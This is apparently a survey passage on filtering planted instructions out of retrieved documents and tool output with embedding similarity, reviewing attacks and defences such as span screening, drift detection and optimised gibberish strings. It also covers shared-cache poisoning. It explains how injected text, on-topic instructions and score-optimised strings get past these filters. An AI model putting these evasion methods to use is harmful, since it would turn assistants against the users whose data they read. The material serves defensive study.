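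Inserting a foreign passage can even raise the score. Suppose the passage alone scores 0.30 against the request, which is a poor match. If it makes up 10% of the document, the document scores (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30) / 0.906 = 0.83, up from 0.80, because the passage adds a part of the request's vector that the original lacked.

A high baseline similarity makes the insertion even harder to detect. In the earlier model with one shared direction, a document that is half inserted text has a cosine of 0.89 with its original when the baseline is 0.6, compared with 0.71 when the baseline is zero.

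The share w is measured in the vector and can differ from the share of the words. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that the average cosine between a pooled vector and the k sentences that make it up is √(1 − C(k − 1)/k), where C is the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs of sentences. For ten sentences with an average pair cosine of 0.5, this gives 0.74. For ten unrelated sentences it gives only 0.32, because their vectors partly cancel and leave a short average vector. A foreign sentence therefore changes the vector of a rambling document more. If the other nine sentences have pair cosines of 0.5, the vector with the foreign sentence has a cosine of 0.989 with the original. If the nine are unrelated, the cosine is 0.949.

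Gao and colleagues also tested the formula on the encoder bge-large, which processed each group of ten sentences as one text instead of averaging their vectors. The more varied the sentences were, the further their vectors lay from the vector of the whole text, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Averaging is a good but inexact guide to what encoders do.

### Where real encoders depart from the average

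Attention mixes the token vectors before pooling, so some parts of a document can influence the final vector more than others. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, fitted each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentence vectors. The fit accounted for about 88% of the variance on average, across eight encoders and five collections. Early sentences tended to get larger weights, even after the researchers shuffled the sentences.

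They also inserted placeholder text into documents. The table shows the cosine between the original and the altered document when it made up 20% of the total content. The averaging model predicts 0.970 in this case. The rows group the encoders by how they represent each token's position.

| Position method | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (a vector for each position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
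| Rotary (a rotation for each position) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi (attention adjusted for distance) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

For the first two groups, the model's predictions are nearly right for filler at the end and much too optimistic for filler at the start. Some late insertions may have looked harmless simply because the researchers cut off the end of any text that was too long for an encoder, so part of the filler may never have been embedded. A similarity filter can have the same gap, since text beyond the encoder's limit has a share of zero, whatever it contains. The language model behind the filter may still process that text.

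The preference for early text can be very strong in long documents. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles in different orders and compared each article's vector with the vector of the whole. If three unrelated articles had equal weight, each would score 0.58. In German, the encoder mGTE gave the first article 0.94 and the other two 0.43. Its English scores were much closer, at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64. Another encoder, jina-v3, uses mean pooling, but its English scores were still 0.79, 0.51 and 0.46, so equal weights at the pooling step do not guarantee equal influence.

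Search tests also show a bias toward the start of a text. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), the ranking score of an OpenAI encoder fell from 85 when the answer began in the first 100 characters of a passage to 71 when it began after the 500th. A cross-encoder's score stayed at about 94. According to *PosIR* (2026), the bias grows with document length, though one encoder, NV-Embed-v2, favours the end.

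The pooling method alone does not determine which position an encoder favours. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports that encoders that use the last token's vector depend heavily on the end of the text. But in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Embedding, which pools this way, scored 89 on questions about the first third of a passage and 66 on questions about the last third. Training data may explain more. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), encoders trained on evidence from the beginning, middle or end of documents came to favour the position they were trained on. Training on a balanced mix reduced the sensitivity to position by 56% to 75% compared with the most skewed version.

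Michail and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by spreading attention more evenly across the document. For Qwen3-Embedding, one setting raised the score for the last third to 76 and lowered the score for the first third to 83. Embedding each segment separately and averaging the vectors also reduced the bias in most cases, but it lowered scores on a multilingual search benchmark by 4.5 to 10.4 points. These changes help a search engine find late material, but they can do little for a filter, because perfectly even weights would only reproduce the averaging model, in which a 10% insertion leaves a cosine of 0.994.

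Text length can also affect cosine similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average cosine between them. With BGE, the average rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 words, while with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A developer who sets a threshold for BGE on short passages may therefore find it too lenient for long ones. The effect could be larger or smaller in a filter, which often compares a long document with a short request.

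### Product pages with planted instructions

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement with real planted instructions. The attacker controlled the text of one product page and wanted a chatbot to recommend that product first. A language model wrote the insertions and revised them according to how high the chatbot ranked the product. On average, the insertions closed 58% of the gap between the product's usual rank and the top when the chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 83% when it used GPT-4 Turbo.

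The attack works only if the search system still retrieves the altered page, so the researchers also compared embeddings. The median cosine similarity was 0.93 between an altered page and its original, and 0.47 between two arbitrary pages. Nearly all altered pages scored at least 0.8 against their originals, and 99% of arbitrary pairs scored below about 0.71. A threshold of 0.75 would therefore have rejected almost all arbitrary pairs while accepting nearly every altered page.

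These insertions were long relative to the pages and related to their content. The pages had at most 1,000 characters and the published examples of insertions have roughly 500 or more, which is at least a third of the combined text. In the averaging model, an unrelated passage that made up a third of the text would leave a cosine of 0.89. The measured figure was higher, probably partly because the insertions named and praised the product on the page.

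An insertion can leave a trace in the vector even when the cosine is high. When given a clean copy for comparison, Sekar and colleagues' trained encoders caught most injected emails, though they did worst on attempts to replace the model's task or bypass its safety rules.

### One random sentence in a relevant passage

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested insertions on a larger scale, with five encoders, four cross-encoders used to re-rank search results, and two language models that grade relevance. Their attacker could add one passage to the collection but had no access to the models' internals. For each question, the researchers took a model's top-scoring passage, added a random sentence from elsewhere in the collection, and ranked the altered passage against the others, including the original.

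The table shows how often the altered passage ranked first and in the top five.

| Model | One sentence at the start | One sentence at the end | Two sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoders** | | | |
| BGE-base | 2.5% / 34.2% | 6.8% / 59.6% | 0.8% / 16.1% |
| BGE-large | 8.7% / 56.3% | 10.7% / 76.3% | 3.5% / 34.6% |
| E5, fine-tuned for search | 9.9% / 66.4% | 23.1% / 83.7% | 3.1% / 39.2% |
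| E5, not fine-tuned | 3.5% / 33.2% | 15.9% / 53.8% | 2.7% / 21.9% |
| Arctic | 8.9% / 56.1% | 14.0% / 83.9% | 2.5% / 32.2% |
| **Cross-encoders** | | | |
| MiniLM | 0.4% / 62.5% | 6.8% / 92.6% | 0.2% / 42.9% |
| MonoT5-base | 0.4% / 57.3% | 16.7% / 96.9% | 0.4% / 34.8% |
| MonoT5-large | 0.0% / 42.1% | 1.4% / 88.0% | 0.0% / 29.1% |
| RankT5 | 7.2% / 74.4% | 14.2% / 97.3% | 3.1% / 55.9% |

Passages in the collection average 58 words and 3.5 sentences, so a typical added sentence makes up about 22% of the altered text. The averaging model then predicts that the passage keeps about 96% of its score. With that score, it often stays in the top five but rarely beats the original. Placing the insertion at the start or adding a second sentence lowers the score more, which also fits what is known about encoders.

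A fixed threshold would probably let through far more of these passages. The encoders ranked each passage against 8.8 million others, so one that fell to twentieth place would count as a failed attack, even though its score could still be well above a filter's threshold. The attack was also crude, because the researchers chose the sentences at random, whereas an attacker can optimise the wording against the encoder.

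Cross-encoders, which process the question and passage together, did not solve the problem. With the sentence at the end, the altered passage reached their top five in 88% to 97% of cases. That rate is higher than the encoders', but the cross-encoders ranked only 100 candidates from a keyword search, so the figures are not directly comparable.

When Tamber and Lin replaced the random sentences with hateful ones of similar length, all five encoders ranked the altered passages in the top five slightly more often. For BGE-large, the rate rose from 70% to 79%.

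An attacker doesn't need to know which passages already rank highly. GPT-4o wrote a relevant passage of about 50 words for each question, and the researchers put a random sentence in front. BGE-large ranked these passages first 32% of the time, compared with 9% for altered passages from the collection. Tamber and Lin suggest that generated passages do better because they are more coherent and complete. Another likely reason is that they don't compete with an unaltered original in the collection. For MiniLM, using generated passages instead of altered ones raised the share ranked first from 0.4% to 35.5%, but the share in the top five rose only from 62.5% to 68.5%.

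### Question words in an irrelevant passage

Tamber and Lin also tried the opposite attack, known as query stuffing. They placed the user's question, repeated up to three times, in front of a random passage or a string of random words.

| Encoder | Random passage, question once | Random passage, three times | Random words, three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6% | 42.9% | 74.6% |
| BGE-large | 1.4% | 34.0% | 73.4% |
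| E5, fine-tuned for search | 0.0% | 46.8% | 53.4% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | 18.4% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| Arctic | 4.3% | 42.5% | 63.3% |

Inserting only the question's keywords also worked, but less well. Cross-encoders were vulnerable too. They ranked random passages containing three copies of the question in the top five 43% to 61% of the time.

To produce these results, the encoders must give the repeated question much more weight than its length implies. Three copies of a six-word question in front of a 58-word passage make up 24% of the text, so plain averaging would give a cosine of only 0.30 with the question. The question's position at the start probably adds to its weight. The higher rates for random words fit the result of Gao and colleagues, because the vectors of unrelated words partly cancel and leave the question a larger share of the whole.

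The form of the query also matters. In a collection where the queries are scientific claims, BGE-large ranked a text made of one copy of the claim followed by random words first 86% of the time, compared with about 3% on the main test. A claim is a statement, so a copy of it looks much more like a relevant passage than a copy of a question does. Filters often use statements, such as system prompts and approved instructions, as reference texts, and these may be similarly easy to imitate.

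### Containing an answer and containing only an answer

The language-model judges scored the two attacks very differently. GPT-4o gave almost no stuffed passage a high score, even when it contained three copies of the question. But when a relevant passage began with one random sentence, GPT-4o gave it a perfect score of 3 in 53.2% of cases and at least 2 in 97.9%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave a perfect score in 22.6%.

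The grading scale explains much of this. A passage earns a 3 if it is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer, and a 2 if it has some answer that may be unclear or surrounded by extraneous information. A passage with an added sentence still contains its answer, but a stuffed passage only repeats the question, so a judge looking for an answer finds none. Encoders are easier to fool with stuffing because they score a passage's resemblance to the question, which repeating the question increases.

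On this scale, a score of 2 for an altered passage is correct. Only the perfect scores are errors, because a passage containing a random sentence is not dedicated to the question. GPT-4o's errors also did not vary sensibly with the amount or position of the foreign text. Perfect scores fell to 30.6% when the sentence came at the end, the reverse of the pattern for encoders, and rose slightly to 55.7% when two sentences came at the start.

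A page can contain relevant material without all of it being relevant. Suppose a retrieved page tells the mortgage customer that overpayments of up to 10% a year are free, then adds an instruction to waive the customer's early repayment charge. For search, it is enough that the page contains something relevant, since a useful page often includes other things. A filter against planted instructions needs something closer to a check that everything on the page is relevant, so the worst sentence matters more than the best. A whole-document vector measures neither of these, because it blends the sentences together. Scoring smaller pieces separately would at least keep them apart.

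Training for search may make the mismatch worse. The fine-tuned version of E5 kept altered passages in the top five 66.4% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the version without fine-tuning. Tamber and Lin suggest that fine-tuning may have made the encoder more likely to ignore irrelevant sentences. This is useful in search, but a security filter needs to detect those sentences.

### What the defences cost

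The researchers trained two small classifiers to recognise altered passages. They trained both on stuffed passages and on relevant passages with added sentences, which were random for one classifier and hateful for the other.

The first missed at most 2.2% of the altered passages of any kind in every collection except a set of COVID-19 papers, where it missed 8.9% of the random sentences and 12.7% of the hateful ones. It also flagged 1.2% of the passages in the main collection, or about 106,000 of 8.8 million.

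The second classifier missed 12% to 26% of the random sentences. It also flagged 12.6% of the passages in a collection of finance questions and answers, possibly because they contain informal and coarse language. A detector trained on one kind of insertion can therefore miss other kinds and flag harmless text written in an unfamiliar style. Neither classifier was tested against an attacker who rewrote the added sentence to blend in.

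Tamber and Lin also added two instructions to GPT-4o's grading prompt. GPT-4o had to give a 0 to any passage with harmful content irrelevant to the question, and could not give a 3 to a passage with completely unrelated content. The table shows the results on the 2019 set of questions, averaged over the positions and numbers of inserted sentences.

| Measure | Original prompt | Defensive prompt |
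|---|---|---|
| Random sentences: score of 3 | 42.5% | 9.8% |
| Random sentences: score of 2 or 3 | 96.6% | 89.5% |
| Hateful sentences: score of 3 | 24.0% | 0.9% |
| Hateful sentences: score of 2 or 3 | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| Average gap from human grades | 0.563 | 0.637 |

The gap from human grades on ordinary passages widened by 13%, and by 22% on the 2020 questions, from 0.461 to 0.564. The defence caused this loss of accuracy but greatly improved results for hateful sentences. For random sentences, the new instruction ruled out only the top score, and most of the affected passages dropped from 3 to 2. A system that accepts a 2 would have lost the same accuracy and still let through nine in ten of them.

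## Screening a document span by span against the request

A filter can avoid this blending by splitting the document into spans, usually a sentence or two each, and scoring each one separately against the user's request. It keeps the best spans and drops the rest. In the averaging model, an unrelated passage that barely lowers the whole document's score would get 0 if scored alone. Span-by-span scoring is the strictest form of the relevance test because relevant text elsewhere on the page can't raise an irrelevant sentence's score.

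### How long should a span be?

*Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) describes a system for preparing documents for search and names two problems with span length. One is score dilution, in which a relevant sentence contributes little to the average of a long span. The other is score fragmentation, in which short spans split an answer into pieces that each score poorly. The system searches with pieces of about 320 tokens, then gives the language model up to 3,500 tokens of the text around each match. That works for search but would defeat a security filter, because the surrounding text could contain the planted instruction.

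The best length also depends on the question. In *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026), searches for specific facts worked best with pieces of 128 tokens, while results for research questions kept improving as the pieces grew to 2,048 tokens.

A span that mixes useful text with an injected instruction is the worst case for a filter, which has to pass or drop the span whole. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when an attacker inserts text at a random place. Of the sentence-length segments that contained any injected text, 55% contained nothing else. They then split sentences further, wherever the embeddings of two neighbouring words had a cosine below 0. This raised the share of purely injected segments to 72% and shortened the average segment from 17.9 words to 10.8. It also made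 their method for finding the injected text more accurate, raising its overlap score from 0.83 out of 1 for whole sentences to 0.92. Single words scored only 0.81 because they carry too little context.

Short pieces are hard to judge even for detectors trained on injections. In the same study, a detector that rarely made mistakes on whole documents missed 81% of the contaminated segments, and 63% after retraining on segments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, found a smaller drop. Their best detector caught about 99% of injected documents, but when judging one sentence at a time it removed between 80% and 100% of the instructions, depending on the style and position of the attack. A cosine filter has the same difficulty with a sentence such as "Send it to them today", whose embedding contains almost no information about a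 topic.

An instruction can also extend over several pieces. Jia and colleagues tested this with an injection spread over three product reviews. The retrained detector missed 32% of the contaminated reviews and flagged 44% of the clean ones when it judged each review separately. Their full method, which applies the same detector to growing groups of reviews, missed 2% and flagged 1%.

### Code, tables and tool output

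MINE, the defence by Phan and colleagues, cuts text at sentence boundaries and joins neighbouring sentences until each span has at least 50 characters. This relies on the punctuation of ordinary prose, but source code, tables and JSON (a format programs use to exchange data) may contain no full stops, so the splitter can return one large span with the planted instruction inside it. Phan and colleagues list this as the method's main limitation.

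Cutting a document at a fixed length can separate things that belong together. *CelloAI* (2025) gives the example of C++ code in which an error-handling block is separated from the code it protects. *cAST* (2025) found that cutting a program along its syntax tree, which records how its parts nest, gave consistently better search results than cutting it into fixed-size groups of lines.

Tables need their own rules, and *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that most existing methods ignore rows and columns. A cell containing "5%" could be an interest rate or a repayment charge, so without its heading, its cosine with a customer's question means very little.

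### How MINE chooses spans

The simplest span filter ranks the spans by their cosine with the request. MINE scores a set of spans together, with this objective:

relevance − 0.4 × spread

To calculate the relevance of a set, MINE averages the spans' vectors and rescales the average to length one. If s is the cosine between this average and the request, then

relevance = −½ log(1 − s²)

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.14 for s = 0.5 and 0.51 for s = 0.8. In information theory, the formula gives the mutual information of two quantities, or how much one reveals about the other, when they jointly follow a bell curve (a bivariate Gaussian distribution) with correlation s. MINE uses the cosine in place of the correlation.

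Embeddings need not follow that distribution, and the formula uses only the cosine of the texts' embeddings. For positive values, the result rises whenever the cosine rises, so the relevance term is a rescaled cosine and ranks any two sets exactly as the cosine would. The rescaling affects the balance with the spread penalty, because raising s by 0.01 adds about 0.007 to the relevance term at s = 0.5 but about 0.022 at s = 0.8.

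The spread is the average squared distance from each kept span to their rescaled average. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 × (1 − cosine), so this term also depends only on cosines.

An invented example shows why the penalty matters. Spans A and B both help to answer the request. Each has a cosine of 0.6 with it, and they have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. Span X is a planted instruction, with a cosine of 0.4 with the request and 0.2 with A. If the filter can keep two spans, it could compare these pairs:

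| Pair | s | Relevance | Spread | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| A and X | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The relevance term alone would select the pair with the planted instruction, even though X is less similar to the request than B is. This happens because the parts of A and X unrelated to the request point in different directions and partly cancel in the average. The spread penalty reverses the choice. Phan and colleagues saw the same effect with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Adding the penalty cut the attack success rate from 11.96% to 0.46% and raised the share of questions the model answered correctly from 79.54% to 84.32%.

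Comparing every possible set would take too long, since even 20 spans have more than a million subsets. MINE instead gives all spans equal weights that add up to 1, then adjusts the weights in 20 small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective. It keeps the spans with the largest weights, 5 for short documents and 40 for long ones, in descending order of weight.

This procedure has no threshold. MINE passes the same number of spans whether the document is excellent or entirely irrelevant, so it relies on the search step to find useful documents.

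### Results against off-topic instructions

Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer and a planted instruction. They used five styles of attack, from a bare instruction to a conversation that leads gradually from the document's topic to the attacker's. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Defence | Correct answers | Attack success |
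|---|---|---|
| None | 39.43% | 70.49% |
| Keep the five spans with the highest cosine | 84.29% | 7.64% |
| MINE | 91.93% | 0.55% |

Plain cosine ranking prevented about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and MINE prevented most of the rest. MINE's gain in accuracy over cosine ranking is about the same size as the drop in attack success, so the gain probably comes mostly from questions that the attacker no longer diverted. On passages without an attack, MINE hardly changed accuracy (92.51% without it, 92.22% with it).

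The researchers chose the penalty of 0.4 using these same questions, which could slightly inflate the results. But MINE did about as well on a second collection of questions, with 93.98% correct answers and 0.49% attack success. It also remained effective when a language model expanded the 694 passages to an average of 4,032 words, with 89.25% correct answers and 0.43% attack success.

All 694 questions can be answered from a single span, because the researchers discarded those that couldn't when they built the long version. The test therefore doesn't show how MINE performs on a question that needs facts from two different subjects, where the spread penalty could remove the facts from one of them.

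The planted instructions were also easy to separate from the documents. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for a benchmark, covering phishing, advertising and propaganda, and used the same ones in two collections of documents rather than fitting them to particular passages. Even the conversational attack, which succeeded 97.84% of the time without a defence, succeeded only 0.14% of the time against MINE. That attack opens on the document's topic but leads to an instruction on a different one, and cutting the text into spans probably separated the two.

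Phan and colleagues also tried MINE on agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In 510 test cases, a tool's output contained an instruction to take a harmful action. Here the researchers changed how MINE cut the text, how many spans it kept and the order in which it returned them. A response counted as valid if it had the correct format for the next action. Attack success was the share of valid responses that chose the attacker's tool.

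| Defence | Qwen3-30B: valid | Qwen3-30B: attack success | Llama-3.1-70B: valid | Llama-3.1-70B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 98.80% | 98.80% | 96.50% |
| Clustering filter | 99.41% | 0.04% | 88.20% | 0.99% |
| MINE | 99.60% | 0.12% | 90.20% | 2.06% |

The clustering filter compares spans only with each other and ignores the request. It did slightly better than MINE at stopping attacks here. Phan and colleagues explain that the injected field in a compact tool output is a single obvious outlier. On the short passages, with the same Llama model, 52.28% of attacks got past the filter. The figures don't show whether the agents finished their users' tasks, and a filter that removed useful data along with the injected instruction could still produce valid responses.

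### Instructions that match the topic

MINE works if planted text is off topic, so that it scores poorly against the request, and lies far from the other spans. An attacker can make both conditions false by writing about the document's subject. In the invented example, suppose X had a cosine of 0.6 with the request and 0.9 with A. The pair A and X would then have an objective of 0.22, the same as A and B, so the filter would not rank the harmless pair higher.

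A stronger spread penalty would not help, because an on-topic instruction adds little spread. The screen might even keep the instruction over a useful sentence about a less common detail. Some harmful instructions, such as the one to waive a mortgage customer's early repayment charge, match the topic without any disguise.

Phan and colleagues tested this against an adaptive attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings and hid the instructions in on-topic spans. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The second row is for a defence that repeats the user's request after the document.

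| Defence | Short: correct | Short: attack success | Long: correct | Long: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.69% | 90.20% | 2.88% | 98.85% |
| Repeat the request | 79.97% | 16.28% | 58.50% | 39.77% |
| MINE | 85.45% | 4.76% | 65.13% | 23.20% |

MINE still stopped most attacks. But on long documents, attack success rose from 0.43% to 23.20%, and accuracy fell by 24 points.

The long documents probably fared worse for two reasons. MINE keeps 40 spans from them instead of five, which leaves more places for planted text. Most of the surrounding text was also background that a language model had been told to write without mentioning the answer, so a planted instruction written to match the topic competed mainly with sentences that were only loosely relevant to the question.

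Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence in this test. The comparison, if anything, favours the other defences, because the attacker designed the texts against MINE, and texts aimed at the others might have beaten them more often. But even with MINE, the system follows the attacker in nearly a quarter of cases, so it is hard to call secure.

Replacing the cosine with a different score can solve part of the problem. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, use a model trained on natural language inference to check whether each sentence contradicts the user's instruction. They flag the sentences that stand out most from the rest of the document. This avoids a fixed threshold, but it removes at least one sentence even from a clean document. The method also needs a separate check for commands that don't contradict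 the user's task, such as a request to answer in German during a translation.

### Comparing a text with a clean copy

Another way to avoid relying on topic is to compare a text with a version of itself that contains no attack. The detector by Sekar and colleagues measures the drift between an email and its clean counterpart, and it caught most of the injected emails in their test.

GPT-3.5 produced the clean counterparts by rewriting each injected email to keep the original task and remove the malicious part. The researchers then trained the encoders on pairs labelled as similar (two clean texts) or not similar (an injected text and its clean version). Training used about 7% of the data and took 15 to 18 minutes per encoder. The method is called "zero-shot", but the term describes only its use after this training.

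The reported results all come from trained encoders, so they do not show how much an ordinary encoder would detect. The averaging model suggests that it would detect little when a long email contains a short insertion. Training can improve detection by moving the embeddings of injected texts away from those of clean ones.

It is less clear what the encoders learned to recognise. In four of the five published examples, the "clean" email still asks the assistant to send a message to the attacker's address. The rewrite removed fake system markers, claims of authority or garbled text but left the request. An attacker who made the same request politely would produce text close to what the encoders learned to treat as clean. If GPT-3.5 wrote both texts in the clean pairs but only one in each of the other pairs, the encoders may also have learned to recognise its style.

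The threshold may not work on a real mailbox either. The software sets it by fitting two bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for injected pairs. Its target is to flag about half of all pairs, with false alarms limited to 3%. That target suited the test, where half of the pairs contained an attack. A mailbox with ten attacks among 10,000 emails has too few injected texts to form a second curve.

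The larger obstacle is that drift detection needs a clean copy, and Sekar and colleagues do not explain where one would come from outside the test. A language model could rewrite every email as it arrives, but then the operator could use the rewrite and would hardly need the drift score. The rewriting model would also have to read the hostile text. Drift detection makes more sense where an approved version already exists, as when someone has edited a system prompt, although Frias's audit found that an untrained cosine can fail completely there.

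### Using the rest of the document for comparison

A filter can check each sentence in a document by comparing the text with and without it. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, embed the user's request together with the whole document, then embed the same text without one sentence and subtract the second vector from the first. They feed this difference and the sentence's own embedding to a small trained classifier to decide whether to delete the sentence.

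The difference vector contains more information than a drift score. In the averaging model, a foreign passage that makes up 10% of the text produces a difference vector only about 0.11 long, but the vector points roughly towards the foreign passage. The cosine discards this direction, while a classifier can learn which directions are typical of planted instructions.

The table shows results on two collections of agent tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The adaptive attacker could try different wordings on the defended agent but did not know how the detector worked.

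| Measure | AgentDojo: no defence | AgentDojo: detector | AgentDyn: no defence | AgentDyn: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks | 59.6% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 3.5% |
| Success of adaptive attacks | 52.5% | 8.0% | 35.1% | 8.6% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 65.8% | 57.6% | 46.7% | 36.7% |

These adaptive results are not comparable to MINE's 23.20% on long documents, which looks worse, because the attacker in the MINE test knew the whole defence and the tasks were different. With the detector, agents completed 8 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks even when there was no attack, whereas MINE lowered accuracy on clean passages by only 0.29 points.

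Liu and colleagues lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks further by adding paraphrased instructions to the training data. On AgentDojo, the rate fell to 0%, with a modest drop in completed tasks. The best amount of added data varied between kinds of task. For banking, the extra training greatly reduced successful attacks with almost no drop in completed tasks, but for tasks on the software site GitHub, it prevented few attacks and greatly reduced the number of completed tasks.

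Like MINE, this detector keeps or removes whole units of text. If an attacker works an instruction into a sentence that the user needs, removing the instruction also removes the needed information. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the detector fast, and suggest that dividing the text more finely could reduce the loss.

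## Text optimised to score as similar

The adaptive attacker in the MINE test got past the filter by writing instructions about the document's subject. An attacker who can measure similarity scores can instead have a computer search for text that scores as similar, whether or not it means anything.

### Why unrelated texts must sometimes match

Suppose an encoder outputs 768 numbers and a filter treats two texts as a match at a cosine of 0.8. At most about 10³⁸⁵ vectors can all score below 0.8 against one another, regardless of how the encoder was trained. But about 10⁵⁰⁶ different strings of 256 characters can be typed on an English keyboard. Some of those strings must therefore match an enormous number of others, nearly all of them gibberish.

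This count doesn't prove that a particular request has a meaningless match, because an ideal encoder could place all gibberish in one region, far from any real sentence. Only experiments can show whether real encoders do this.

A system can have collisions and still be secure. Cryptographic hash functions, which programs use to check passwords and files, also map many inputs to fewer outputs. They resist attack because changing one character of the input changes about half of the output bits, so an attacker can't learn from a failed attempt how to improve the next one. But a small change to a text usually moves its similarity score a little, up or down, so an attacker can see which changes help.

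An attacker can find text that passes a filter in far fewer tries if the filter reveals similarity scores instead of only whether the text passed. Similarly, a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits can take ten billion tries to open, but it would take at most 100 if it showed how many dials were right. Hiding the scores gives limited protection, because many encoders are public and an attacker can run a copy.

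### Meaningless strings that outscore the answer

In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) tested whether such a search can push gibberish above real answers. The simulated attacker could see an encoder's scores but not its internal workings. The search maximised only the cosine between a 256-character string and a query, and rejected any string that contained a word from the query. Gupta then compared the result with the passage that the same encoder scored highest among those that people had judged relevant.

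The test covered five encoders and seven collections, with 256 queries for each of the 35 pairings. In 32 pairings, the strings had a higher average score than the best relevant passages. In 28, the typical string ranked first in the whole collection. Averaged over the collections, the string won for 96% of queries with E5 and for 73% to 85% with the other four encoders.

All three exceptions involved ArguAna, a collection of arguments. With BGE-M3, the strings scored about as high there as elsewhere, but the best relevant passages scored 0.76 instead of 0.53 to 0.65. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments of almost 200 words, which may let relevant passages match them more closely.

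Gupta ran several controls on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts. The table shows average scores.

| Text | E5 | BGE-base | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best relevant passage | 0.838 | 0.802 | 0.540 |
| Random characters | 0.742 | 0.575 | 0.263 |
| Random edits, as many as the search tried | 0.743 | 0.575 | 0.265 |
| Optimised string | 0.902 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Words of the query, repeated | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.818 |

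Random characters almost never scored higher than the best passage. They still scored 0.742 with E5 because its baseline similarity is high, but the optimised strings scored much higher. A threshold low enough to pass the typical best passage would also pass the typical optimised string, so recalibrating the scores would not help.

Repeating the query's words worked at least as well as using the optimised strings, but a keyword search also ranked the texts with repeated words first 98.8% of the time. The keyword search ranked the optimised strings first only 1.9% of the time across the five collections where Gupta checked, so those strings did not succeed by copying the query's words.

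The strings may still contain traces of meaning. An encoder cuts an unfamiliar string into short pieces, and some of these may be fragments of relevant words, which Gupta's ban on whole query words would not exclude. When the search could use only digits and symbols, the strings won for 38–57% of SciFact queries, compared with 85–98% when it could also use letters. Letters therefore matter a great deal, though removing them also left the search with fewer characters to choose from. Gupta leaves the mechanism to later work.

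A limit on the number of tries would have to be strict to be useful. In the 15 combinations where Gupta tracked progress, the search had succeeded for 59% of queries after a tenth of the effort, and for 89% by the end.

Late interaction, which compares texts token by token, was more resistant to the optimised strings. With ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token, the best relevant passages had a higher average score than the strings on five of the seven collections. The strings outscored them for only 2% of queries on ArguAna, but for about 60% on two other collections. A cross-encoder scored the relevant passage higher in 94.4% of pairs. This is weak evidence about strings optimised against the cross-encoder itself, which could score higher.

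### Collisions in a shared cache

Gibberish that ranks first in a search is mostly a nuisance, because it pushes out a useful passage but carries no message. A collision can do more harm in a cache that several customers share, because the cache then gives one customer an answer it stored for another.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that this weakness is inherent. A cache saves money by giving similar questions the same stored answer, but a cryptographic hash must give similar inputs very different outputs. A cache that tolerates paraphrases therefore can't resist collisions as well as a cryptographic hash can.

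They also give a lower bound on false matches. Let g be the share of incoming questions for which a stored answer would be right, and h the share that the cache answers with it. Then

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − g/h

Suppose the answer is right for 200 of 10,000 questions and the cache uses it for 500. At most 200 of those uses can be correct, so at least 300 are wrong, and the formula gives 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. If the cache uses the answer for only 150 questions, the formula gives −0.33, which is uninformative because anywhere from none to all of the 150 uses could be wrong.

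The bound holds for any matching rule, even a random one, because it comes only from counting questions. It shows that a cache that matches too freely must make mistakes, but this has little to do with embeddings or attackers. Tolerating paraphrase also doesn't force unrelated questions to match. The case for a serious weakness therefore depends on the experiments.

In attacks on a cache that matches prompts by embedding similarity, the attacker is another customer of the same service. They can send prompts and observe the replies and response times, but don't know the encoder, its scores or the threshold. They add optimised text to a malicious prompt so that its embedding moves close to that of a question they expect another customer to ask. The search for this text also rewards fluent wording, to avoid filters that look for odd text. The system answers the malicious prompt and stores the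 reply, which the cache returns when the victim asks the expected question.

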